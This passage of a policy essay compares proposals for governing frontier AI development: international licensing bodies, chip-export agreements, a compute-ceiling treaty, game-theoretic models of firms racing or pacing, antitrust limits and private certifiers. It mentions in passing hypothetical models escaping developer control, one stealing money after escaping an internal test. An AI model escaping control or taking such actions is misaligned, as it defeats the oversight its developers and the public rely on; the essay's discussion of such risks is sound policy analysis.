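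| Belfield | National regulator, in time | 10^26 FLOP | National auditors, with monitoring by an international agency | A halt to the run and possible sanctions; no advanced chips for a country that does not comply |
| Scher and colleagues | US and Chinese inspectors together | 10^22 FLOP, with a ban above 10^24 | An international technical body, the United States and China | Sanctions, surrender of chips and, as a last resort, force |

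GPT-4 would have needed no permission at Belfield's threshold, but it would have exceeded the MIRI treaty's ceiling twentyfold.

### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues would leave licensing to governments and create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to check them. The IAIO would write minimum standards and certify the countries whose laws and regulators met them. They model it partly on the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' measures against money laundering and lists those whose measures it finds weak. An IAIO standard could require a country to license frontier models, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about a thousand AI chips. A data centre that supplied computing power to an unlicensed firm would face penalties and could lose its licence.

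Enforcement would fall to certified countries, because the IAIO itself could not punish anyone. They would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to them. Governments often leave such enforcement to others, because punishing a trading partner is costly and every country benefits no matter which one does it. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country that failed to adopt them would itself be uncertified. Enforcement would then happen by default, and governments would have to act together to avoid it. But the arrangement depends on its largest markets. If one of them left, others might follow, and the mandatory restrictions could give way to voluntary ones.

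The main reason for certifying countries instead of companies is to protect developers' secrets. An international inspector inside a leading developer could learn its methods and pass them to a rival, which would speed up the race. National regulators instead oversee their own companies and keep what they learn within the country. But the IAIO then relies on each government for much of its evidence about that country's developers. This is a serious gap when the dilemma is between countries, because each government needs to know whether it can trust the others. The proposal also lets countries assess one another, as the US aviation regulator does with foreign aviation authorities.

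The record of similar bodies is encouraging. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. However, some governments may see fast AI development as a route to military or economic dominance, while few see lax rules on money laundering that way.

Certification would stop countries from competing by weakening their safety rules, but two certified countries could keep racing while meeting every standard. As with any licence, it would slow them only if the common standard limited the pace of development, and the IAIO's standards only set minimum requirements for safety.

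### Access to chips as the reward

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes four institutions, which he expects to take years or decades to build. National regulators would first require developers to give notice of very large training runs, then to assess the risks, and eventually to get approval before each run. An International AI Agency would harmonise the national rules, monitor compliance and help countries share in the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that complied with the agency's rules. Finally, the United States, its allies and their companies could carry out frontier training runs in a joint project. This would do more than a licence to end the race among them, because they would be training models together.

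Chip-exporting countries could enforce this plan by withholding chips. A country could not rely on a stockpile for long, because new generations make old chips uncompetitive within months or years. The main suppliers are in five places (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea), so a small group could operate the agreement. Belfield compares a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers with lax rules, to a tax haven. The exporters would have little reason to supply one, because it might endanger them and would undercut their own companies.

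He thinks the agency would probably consist of US allies without China, partly because Americans fear espionage and China is angry about existing export controls. If so, the plan would solve the dilemma among allies but not the one between the United States and China. Denying China chips might lengthen the American lead and so allow more time for caution. But it would not bind Chinese developers to any limit, and it would give China more reason to make its own chips. Belfield replies that the United States already withholds advanced chips from China, and that his agreement would at least let China regain access by accepting checks.

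### A treaty with a ceiling

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China would be at the site, and the run could start only after both had approved it in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. Companies could keep offering existing models to customers but could not train them much further.

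The ceiling is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about three times as much computation to train. The treaty would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. A developer with only 16 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

A fixed ceiling on training computation becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would need only 10^22 a little over four years from now, and a developer could then train it without permission. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods. Its drafters call this "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the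 ceiling effective.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* instead recommends Plan A, a scenario in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the introduction to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with one of the plan's creators, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe it as a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Humanity would spend the extra years making AI safe and spreading its power widely, and would keep the process reversible. *Executive summary*, a digest of the plan by the blogger hardlyworking1, likens the treaty to an arms control deal that lets research on controlling AI continue.

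Even with this slowdown, only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, Rodriguez and Cox write. A government that accepted Plan A would have to manage enormous change, but it would give up much less than under the MIRI treaty, which could make Plan A easier to agree on and to keep.

### One authority or several governments

None of the four designs in the table creates a single world licensor in the strict sense. In three of them, national regulators grant permission, and any international body can only set standards or check compliance. The MIRI treaty comes closest. It would look much like a single authority to a Brazilian developer, who would need the signatures of two foreign governments for a medium-sized training run in Brazil.

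For the United States and China, however, the treaty is a bargain between equals. An Executive Council, which at first has only these two members, directs the technical body that administers the treaty. Each can veto the technical body's decisions, and the Council acts only by consensus, even on inspections of suspected secret sites. If the United States suspected a hidden data centre in China, China would have to agree to the inspection. A formal finding that China had broken the treaty would apparently need China's vote too.

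Scher and colleagues compensate for this by letting each power check on the other independently. Both would have inspectors at declared sites and would keep using their intelligence services. A member with credible evidence of a dangerous project could act against it without the Council's prior consent, though the Council would review the action. The treaty would therefore put other countries under a hierarchy but leave the two leading powers in what political scientists call anarchy, with no authority above them.

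A mutual veto can still help with the dilemma. For training runs that both sides know about, it works as well as an authority above both sides, because neither can start a run without the other's approval. Secret runs are harder to prevent. They are deterred by the fear of discovery and of the other side's response, so the treaty can be only as strong as its means of detection.

### A run that moves abroad

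Suppose an American developer plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, above every threshold in the table, and its own regulator refuses permission. The developer then arranges to train the model in country X, which has joined no agreement and has a large data centre full of advanced chips.

Under ControlAI's licences, the training run is illegal in the United States and in any other country with the same law, but legal in X. The American regulator could threaten to withdraw the developer's other licences, and might prosecute its managers if the law covered their conduct abroad. A company willing to leave the United States altogether would have less to fear from these measures.

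Certification would not stop the run in X either, but it would make the resulting model hard to sell. Certified countries would refuse products that rely on it, and X might be unable to buy replacement chips. A developer that depends on foreign customers would probably stay in its home country, but one that wanted the model for its own research, or to sell to the government of X, could still train there. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. Their proposal also covers only civilian AI, so it would exclude a project under the direct authority of X's military.

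Belfield's agreement takes effect earlier, when X tries to buy the chips. If it had been in force for some years, X would have struggled to fill the data centre. In the example the chips are already there, so this run goes ahead and a later one fails for lack of up-to-date hardware. Belfield also discusses chips that slow down or stop unless an outside party keeps renewing their authorisation, and these could be switched off even in X. If X makes its own advanced chips, the agreement can do little to constrain it.

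Plan A is a deal between the United States and China, so it would close off China, the most capable alternative location. It would stop the run in X only if the two governments brought X into the deal or put enough pressure on it.

The MIRI treaty reaches furthest. The United States would have to stop its company from taking part, and no member could sell X chips without special authorisation. The developer could not evade the treaty by renting chips in a member country, because inspectors would monitor those too. If X still allowed the run, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. This would stop the run if members were really willing to use force, which is believable against a small state but much less so against one with nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues themselves point to North Korea, which continued its nuclear programme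 despite sanctions.

### The danger of a world licensor

The leading members of an authority able to stop any training run on Earth could use its powers to hold back economic rivals, spy on foreign companies or harass researchers in the name of safety. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty contains tools that an authoritarian government could abuse, such as centralised chips, monitored training runs and the tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and if it can be controlled at all, perhaps one to ten people will control it. This is a good answer for somebody who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doubts that it is coming would see little benefit to justify the new powers of surveillance.

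The draft's safeguards bar inspectors from removing data from a training site and allow people who report violations to receive asylum. Force must be necessary and proportionate, and the state using it must publicly explain its purpose and the conditions for stopping. The treaty forbids using force as a pretext for regime change or taking territory. Because the Council acts by consensus, neither the United States nor China could use the authority against the other.

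Other countries have much weaker protection. They may recommend changes to the treaty, but the Council does not have to adopt them and can amend the treaty without their votes. A country that objects can leave the treaty after a year's notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large groups of chips, and it remains a possible target of force. Admitting more members to the Council would spread power more widely, but each new member would add another veto.

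Trager and colleagues reduce the danger of abuse by giving the international body, the IAIO, less power. It would not license companies, and it would inspect them only if their government wanted it to. Its board would include countries with and without frontier developers, along with technical experts and civil society groups. These limits may also leave it too weak to stop a determined country, as the run in X shows.

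A plan for building AI jointly offers further safeguards. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would give the United States 52% of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone, but major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, and each member would hold only part of the encrypted model. A licensing authority could copy the voting rule for major decisions, so that the strongest country could not change the limits by itself.

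Voting rules also determine how a halt ends. The MIRI treaty has no expiry date, and Scher and colleagues suggest lifting its restrictions once researchers have successfully solved safety problems for several years and governments have strong controls against misuse. But the United States and China would both have to consent to a permanent increase in the training ceiling. Either could refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as expecting to lose the race that would follow.

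## The case for coordination without a licensing authority

States agree to settle borders, open their markets and limit their weapons, although no higher power can enforce their agreements. A handful of companies might likewise slow down together without a licensing authority. In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane trace much of the cooperation and discord between states to three factors: how far the parties' interests coincide, how many parties there are, and how much their future dealings matter to them now (the "shadow of the future").

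Restraint can be more profitable than racing even in the herders' game, if the developers play it repeatedly. In each round, a developer earns 11 if it races alone and loses 1 if it holds back alone. Each earns 10 if both hold back and nothing if both race. Suppose that A and B play every month, and that each holds back until the other races and then races for good. If A keeps holding back, it earns 10 every month. If A races, it earns 11 once and nothing afterwards. Let d be the value to A today of a unit of profit a month from now. Restraint is then worth 10/(1 − d), which is more than 11 whenever d is above 1/11. Any company that plans beyond the current month meets this condition.

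If B needs n months to discover the breach, A collects 11 in each of those months, and restraint is worthwhile only if dⁿ is at least 1/11. With d = 0.9, A would keep its word even if it could hide a breach for 22 months, but with d = 0.5 the limit is three months. The arrangement also depends on B being able to retaliate later. If A expects AI to automate its research, it may believe that a year's head start would decide the contest permanently, in which case B's threat to race would do little to deter it.

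The number of developers matters because B can punish A only by racing, which also hurts every developer that kept its word. With five developers, the other four may prefer to overlook a breach by the smallest. Axelrod and Keohane add that the success of such tit-for-tat depends on the institutions in which the parties negotiate and on how issues are linked. Linking issues can make punishment more precise. If A rents computing power from B, B can respond to a breach by ending that contract, without hurting the other developers.

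### A contract that the parties pay for

Developers don't need to rely on threats if they can sign a contract that somebody enforces. In *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of her book, Ostrom lets the two herders negotiate before the season starts. A contract takes effect only if both accept it, and they pay an outside enforcer a fee, e. Neither will accept worse terms than the other, so they split the meadow and the fee equally and each earns 10 − e/2. Without a contract each earns nothing, so both will sign if the fee is under 20.

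Ostrom attributes the herders' advantage over a central authority mostly to information. A distant official has to find out how many animals the meadow can feed and who is grazing too many, and may punish the wrong herder. The herders know both better, and either can refuse a contract that the other has based on false figures.

Developers know their own technology better than any official does, but they cannot directly observe each other's training runs, so they would have to pay for inspectors as well as an enforcer. A leading developer may also expect to win the race and so demand better terms than the rest, while one that is behind may not want to give up its chance of catching up. The contract would also not bind a company that had not signed it.

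### How much danger makes two firms slow down

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model a race between two firms with an explicit probability of disaster, which neither of Ostrom's games has. They ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down without government involvement.

Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g, between zero and one. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk may grow as the firm gets further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows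 at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if both advance.

In this model, firms that pace move at speed g, which matches the safety threshold. If both firms race instead, their speed rises by 1 − g and their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is lower than this gain in growth, racing is worthwhile and neither firm will pace for long.

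A second cutoff applies to a firm whose rival races whatever happens. If the firm is slightly ahead, it can keep both of them safe for a while by slowing to speed g until the rival catches up. This reduces its growth by (1 − g)α, because its own capability rises more slowly while the rival's rises as before. It will slow down only if the hazard is greater than this loss. When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, each firm does best to match the other's choice to pace or race.

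The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to one of their examples, with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3. The hazard is constant above the threshold, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Values are multiples of a firm's current profit. An equilibrium is a pair of plans in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own plan.

| Hazard | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Equilibrium if capabilities are visible | Longest delay in discovery that pacing survives |
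|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | Racing only | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing only | Any |

At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be 16% better off if both paced, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. In an example where racing is equally harmful to the firms, Fudenberg and Koh give one firm a small lead and let it pace until its rival draws level, after which both race. The leader ends up with 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had never slowed down. It has no reason to believe that the rival will also pace after catching up. This is the assurance game again, and shared expectations might solve it. Each firm can announce that it will pace for as long as the other does and race forever after any breach. The threat is credible because racing is the best response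 to a rival that races.

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and greater patience all make pacing easier to sustain. When safety progress is faster, firms that pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model speed up, because the threshold sets their speed, but they have less to gain by going faster still. This seems compatible with Gan, whose developers also sped up when safety research improved.

### Where the model stops helping

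Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy does not lead to pacing from every starting point. If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, the leader races forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up growth for a long time while its existing models remained dangerous. The rest of the model therefore offers little reassurance to anyone who thinks AI companies' capabilities are already far ahead of safety research.

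The firms also share one estimate of the hazard, but real developers disagree about it. Judging by the table, a company that believes the hazard is 0.4 will race whatever its competitors do, and a company that believes it is 0.9 will then race too, because racing is its best reply. A licence with a speed limit would hold back both, however low the first company's estimate.

The firms' interests also differ from the public's, because they count a disaster only as the loss of their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the firms also cared about the harm to society. But for some values in the middle range, self-interested firms both earn more by taking turns at risky development, each trusting the other to wait, than by pacing. Taking turns is successful cooperation, but it is more dangerous than staying level with the safety threshold.

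### Models that rivals cannot see

A rival may learn of a breach only after some delay, because it cannot see a model that a developer uses only internally. Fudenberg and Koh represent this delay as a fixed lag, L, between building a capability and deploying it. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival sees anything. The rival then races too but never closes the gap, and the firm that cheated earns higher profits until a disaster occurs.

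The table's last column measures time in units of how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. At a hazard of 0.6, pacing breaks down if discovering a rival's cheating takes longer than 0.09 units. At 0.9, it can take up to 0.61 units. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the danger is only just high enough to make pacing attractive, and it does none when the danger is so high that a firm would pace even after catching its rival cheating.

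Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by admitting an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation such as METR that follows their internal research. In an earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues, however, teams cut precautions when they could see how close their rivals were. Those teams choose only once and cannot respond to one another afterwards, so they can use what they see only to judge how much they need to risk to win. In a continuing race, companies can also use it to detect and punish a breach.

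### Observation and trust when stopping is final

Two months earlier, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) had studied a starker choice, in which two firms advance at the same speed and a firm that stops cannot start again. In the model, the danger comes from advancing the frontier, not from using what already exists, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race has an upper limit. A firm weighs the percentage by which further progress would raise its profit against the hazard, which stays constant or grows as technology advances. At some point the hazard is as large as the gain, even if the firm's rival stands still. If firm A stops there, firm B sees this and stops too, because it would not gain by going on alone. A can foresee this, so it has no reason to continue. The race also has a lower limit, the point at which a firm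 would stop if its rival had never left the start.

The upper limit may still be far beyond what a cautious person would accept. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms compete for market share without deceiving each other or breaking a promise. If they always split the market evenly, both stop at a technology level of about 1.0, and by then the chance of disaster is 22%. If the more advanced firm takes a larger share, then with one set of illustrative values they continue to about 3.5, and the chance rises to 78%.

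The problem is worse when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. Suppose two firms would already like to stop, provided that both do. If they stop together, each has a future worth ten times its current profit. If they race until the disaster, that future is worth 1.2 times current profit, and a firm that stops while its rival never does gets 0.7 times. An endless race is an equilibrium if a firm takes more than 15 units of time on average to learn that the other has stopped, because the first to stop would lose ground for too long. Learning sooner rules out that equilibrium, but each firm would still prefer to stop second, so both keep racing for a while past the upper limit. As the delay in learning gets shorter, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion.

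The last factor is trust, since each firm now suspects that its rival may be of a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh call this type "crazy", but a sincere company that thinks the danger negligible would behave the same way. In the same example, with an average delay of 2, their formulas imply that every equilibrium is a race to disaster if each firm puts the chance that its rival is reasonable below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, reasonable firms may stop at once or never. Above 17%, a firm is willing to stop first if it doubts that its rival will. At 50%, two reasonable firms race for ever with a probability of at most 4.4%.

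These thresholds are low because stopping together is worth so much more than racing in this example. But better observation can still do harm when trust is scarce. Suppose each firm gives its rival an 8% chance of being reasonable. If news of a rival's actions takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, two reasonable firms can stop together on an agreed date. With a shorter delay, each is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so they can no longer stop together. A firm can risk stopping first only when the delay is below about 0.56. A fairly quick inspection scheme could therefore be worse than a slow one, though only between firms that hardly trust each other.

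Two changes to the assumptions would alter these results. If firms could resume after stopping, the upper limit would no longer hold, because threats to start again might support an earlier stop or a longer race. If existing technology remained dangerous after development ended, firms would respond to how fast the hazard grew rather than to its level, so a severe but constant hazard would not stop them. A higher background risk would prolong the race, since firms that may not survive anyway have less to protect.

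### The appeals and pauses of 2026

The heads of two leading developers have described their position in terms similar to those of these models. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he said he thought so. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but, as Fudenberg and Koh quote him, considered it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

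Public statements since then have made the shared wish easier to see. The employees' July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,386 signatures by September. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* that month, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Such declarations help in an assurance game, because each developer needs to know that the others want the same thing. They do little in a prisoner's dilemma, since a developer that means to race also gains if its rivals believe it will hold back.

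Amodei's essay proposed embedded outside evaluators, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. It went beyond a declaration by committing Anthropic to the first of these whatever others did. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Fudenberg and Koh recommend embedded evaluators for shortening the lag, but this will work only if the evaluators can promptly tell rivals what they find. An evaluator bound to secrecy may make a company more careful, but competitors still wouldn't know if it was racing in secret.

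The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also from September, covers internal controls and outside audits. It is voluntary, sets no limit on speed and has no penalty for a breach. Its audits could help developers trust one another's safety procedures. But a developer that has slowed down would not learn from them whether the others have done the same, unless the auditors also reported on speed.

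OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work during 2026, but this is only weak evidence that rivals can slow each other down. Anthropic's six-week postponement of early training ends whether or not others join, so a competitor that ignores it loses nothing. In Gan's model, even lasting restraint by one developer brought about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule. To draw others in, a company would have to announce that it will stay slow as long as its rivals do, and give them a way to check.

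### Agreements that may be illegal

Developers who negotiated such an arrangement might break the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts have long treated an agreement to limit production as one of the clearest examples, because customers get less and the companies can charge more. If three AI companies agreed to delay their next models by a year, their customers would wait for a better product while the companies went on selling the old one without fear of being overtaken. Customers who could prove an illegal agreement might sue for three times their losses.

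A concern for safety is not a sure defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Court held that competitors cannot defend an agreement under antitrust law by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The case for pacing is close to that argument. Developers could respond that the engineers' rule kept prices up, whereas a pause would address a danger to people who buy nothing from them, but relying on that distinction would carry considerable legal risk.

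This is a serious obstacle to Ostrom's contract. Her herders need somebody to enforce their bargain, and no American court would enforce one that it considered illegal. The strategies in Fudenberg and Koh's models are legally safer, since each firm watches the other and decides for itself. Companies that behave alike without agreeing to do so generally stay within the law. However, they would find it much easier to settle on a pace if their executives could talk about it, and a prosecutor would look for a record of such talks.

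Companies can lawfully jointly ask the government to restrict them all, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that antitrust law does not apply to such petitions. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. Both solutions rely on the government, though an exemption would let the companies set the terms.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, warns that frontier developers could violate antitrust law even by sharing safety information with one another. He concludes that they need an intermediary, either the government or a private body. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes several private bodies that would compete under public supervision.

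### Competing private certifiers

Under Ball's plan, a legislature creates a commission that licenses private organisations to set standards for AI developers. A developer can choose one of these organisations as its certifier, which audits it once a year. Ball wants certifiers to examine the whole company, including the models it uses only internally, because models change too often to be a good unit of regulation. Certification could cover testing, resistance to misuse, security and control of models.

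The reward for certification is that victims cannot sue a developer when a customer uses its model to commit fraud or injure somebody. This protection does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the certifier can withdraw it from a company that ignores the standards. It also never covers harm from the developer's own use of its models, so a developer could still be liable if its model escaped from an internal test and began stealing money.

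Competition might tempt developers to pick the most lenient certifier. Ball's proposal would discourage this by making a certifier's clients share the consequences of its failures. Suppose companies A and B both choose certifier C because it asks few questions, and one of B's models then causes a major harm that C negligently failed to prevent. The commission can revoke C's licence, and A then loses its legal protection along with B. Each company therefore has a reason to avoid a certifier that attracts careless clients. But the sanction becomes hard to use if most of the industry has chosen the same certifier, because revoking its licence would strip all those companies of protection at once.

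The plan differs from anarchy because a public body authorises the certifiers, reviews them regularly and can close them down. Unlike a licensing authority, it lets developers train models without permission. A developer that dislikes every certifier can stay outside the system and face ordinary liability in court. Ball regards this option as a useful test of whether the new system is better. He also expects several certifiers to find better methods than one regulator would, partly by using AI for inspections. He designed the system so that either Congress or the states could adopt it, and California has its own auditing laws.

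The plan has a weakness as a remedy for the race, because developers choose whether to take part. A certifier could include a speed limit in its standards, but a developer that wanted to go faster could move to another certifier or leave the system. Leaving would end its legal protection, but it may value that protection less than winning the market. Liability also does little to prevent the worst outcomes, because a company cannot pay damages larger than its assets and nobody could collect them after a true catastrophe.

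Certifiers could be more useful as observers. A body that audited several developers could tell each of them whether the others were keeping to the pace they had announced, without sharing their research or having their executives meet. If the danger is in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, that information might be enough to sustain pacing. Yearly audits would probably be too infrequent, because a developer can advance far in twelve months. A certifier whose clients can leave at any time would also need some protection before it reported that one of them had sped up.

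## The case that a licensing authority would do harm

A licensing authority could slow the race between developers and still do harm. It might shield the largest companies from new competitors, give officials power over firms they dislike, or bind the whole industry to a mistaken rule.

### Protection for incumbents

Tom Wheeler oversaw more than three million radio spectrum licences as chairman of the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he draws on that experience to argue that licences enrich the companies that hold them and keep others out. Broadcasting licences were originally supposed to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices as well as to prevent interference. The industry gradually got these duties weakened or removed. Licence holders became quasi-monopolies, and their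 profits brought them political power, which they used for their own benefit.

A licensing authority could come to serve the firms it regulates, which economists call regulatory capture. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, often to keep out new rivals. He pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. The airline board is perhaps a closer precedent for AI than radio licensing is. A government has to ration radio licences because two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same town, but it could license any number of AI developers.

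A speed limit would protect incumbents even if the authority approved every applicant. Leading developers can accept a common delay because none of them loses its place, but the same delay makes it harder for anyone else to overtake them. Suppose a newcomer has a tenth of the leader's chips. If the leader uses half of its chips for capability research and the newcomer uses 95%, the newcomer has almost a fifth of the leader's research capacity. If a rule limits both to using 5% of their chips for this research, the newcomer has only a tenth. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, published in October 2026, makes the broader complaint that only rich, established companies could easily bear the burden of the rules in Amodei's pacing proposals.

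Supporters of licensing reply that a high threshold would spare almost everyone. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, for example, would apply only to developers of very large models that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or budget more than $1 billion a year for AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under such a threshold, a start-up with $100 million to spend would need no licence, and a company that did need one could afford the lawyers.

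This answer works well for small companies but less well for a serious challenger, which would reach the threshold just as it began to threaten the leaders. The same delay in approval might also hurt the challenger more than an established company. Dean Ball, writing in June 2026 and quoted in Willison (2026), observes that developers recover a large part of a frontier model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. An established company can keep selling its older products while it waits for approval, but a newcomer may have nothing else to sell.

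The threshold may also have to come down. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2023, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that training an image classifier of a given quality became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $23 million in seven years. An authority trying to control a particular dangerous capability would eventually have to license many small companies, while one trying only to slow the race could keep the threshold high as long as the newest models remained expensive. The reply is therefore stronger for a licence meant to slow development than for one meant to prevent misuse.

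Refusing to license AI would not guarantee competition either. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* warns that control of data could entrench a small group of incumbents, and describes computing power as a barrier to competitors. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that many industries the United States deregulated from the late 1970s, including airlines, consolidated further into oligopolies. A licence would raise barriers to entry that are already high, so there would be less competition for it to destroy than Wheeler's comparison suggests.

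### Capture by weak rules

A company can also capture a regulator by ensuring that the rules barely restrict it. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would have required testing, published safety plans and outside evaluations. But the government could have blocked a model only if there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts explains that the Commerce Department would then have had to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and that no other federal agency could have suspended the model.

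Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it was without it. Ramzanali and Lenhart also object that companies would have paid their own evaluators. After safety advocates reacted angrily, Anthropic said that it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei's outline for legislation at the end of November was stricter in some respects. According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), it would let the authorities block training as well as release, and companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm they caused.

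The bill would not have created a training licence, and publicity helped change it. But once an authority exists, companies can press for small concessions in technical standards that few outsiders read. If they succeed, every developer will have a licence and the race will continue.

Sincere concern about safety does not prevent this. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, believes that many people in the companies are sincere in their views on safety, but he also sees commercial motives. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he calls the leading developers vulnerable to cheaper competitors. Many of these competitors offer open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. The article cites a September 2026 report in which Mozilla put open-weight models a little over four months behind the leading closed American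 ones. Restrictions on open-weight models could improve public safety, but they could also greatly benefit the companies that sell access to closed models.

Not every large developer wants a regulator. In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American securities brokers regulate themselves. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake, Ramzanali and Lenhart write. This disagreement counts against the simplest version of the capture theory, in which every incumbent wants a licence because it keeps others out. But FINRA is not a very reassuring model. It relies on federal securities law and supervision by a government agency, and even so, the campaign group Better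 Markets finds little evidence that it polices brokers adequately.

### Full access for a few

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argues that licensing would give AI developers more power relative to the public. He reasons that a general-purpose model, like a computer, can serve almost any purpose, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. A regulator that insists on safety must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. The developer's own staff would still have the full model, and their advantage would grow because they could modify it, use it without restrictions and build its successor with it.

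Other people will then want the same access. Some will train their own models or steal existing ones, and others will seek positions at the licensed companies or the government department that issues the licences. Howard calls the licensing board "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

His argument is strongest if AI becomes extremely powerful, which is also the assumption that makes licensing attractive. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, he thinks licensing would at worst be unnecessary and lead to some regulatory capture, which society could live with. If it becomes the most powerful technology in history, whoever controls access to it could become more powerful than any state. Supporters of licensing cannot answer him by saying AI is extremely dangerous, because he already assumes it may be.

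Supporters of licensing can answer that the public would not have full access without it either. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed though no law requires it, and can use them internally before anyone outside knows what the models can do. An authority with inspectors would at least let someone outside the company observe that use. A training licence could also leave public access unchanged, since it restricts how fast companies build new models, not who may use them afterwards.

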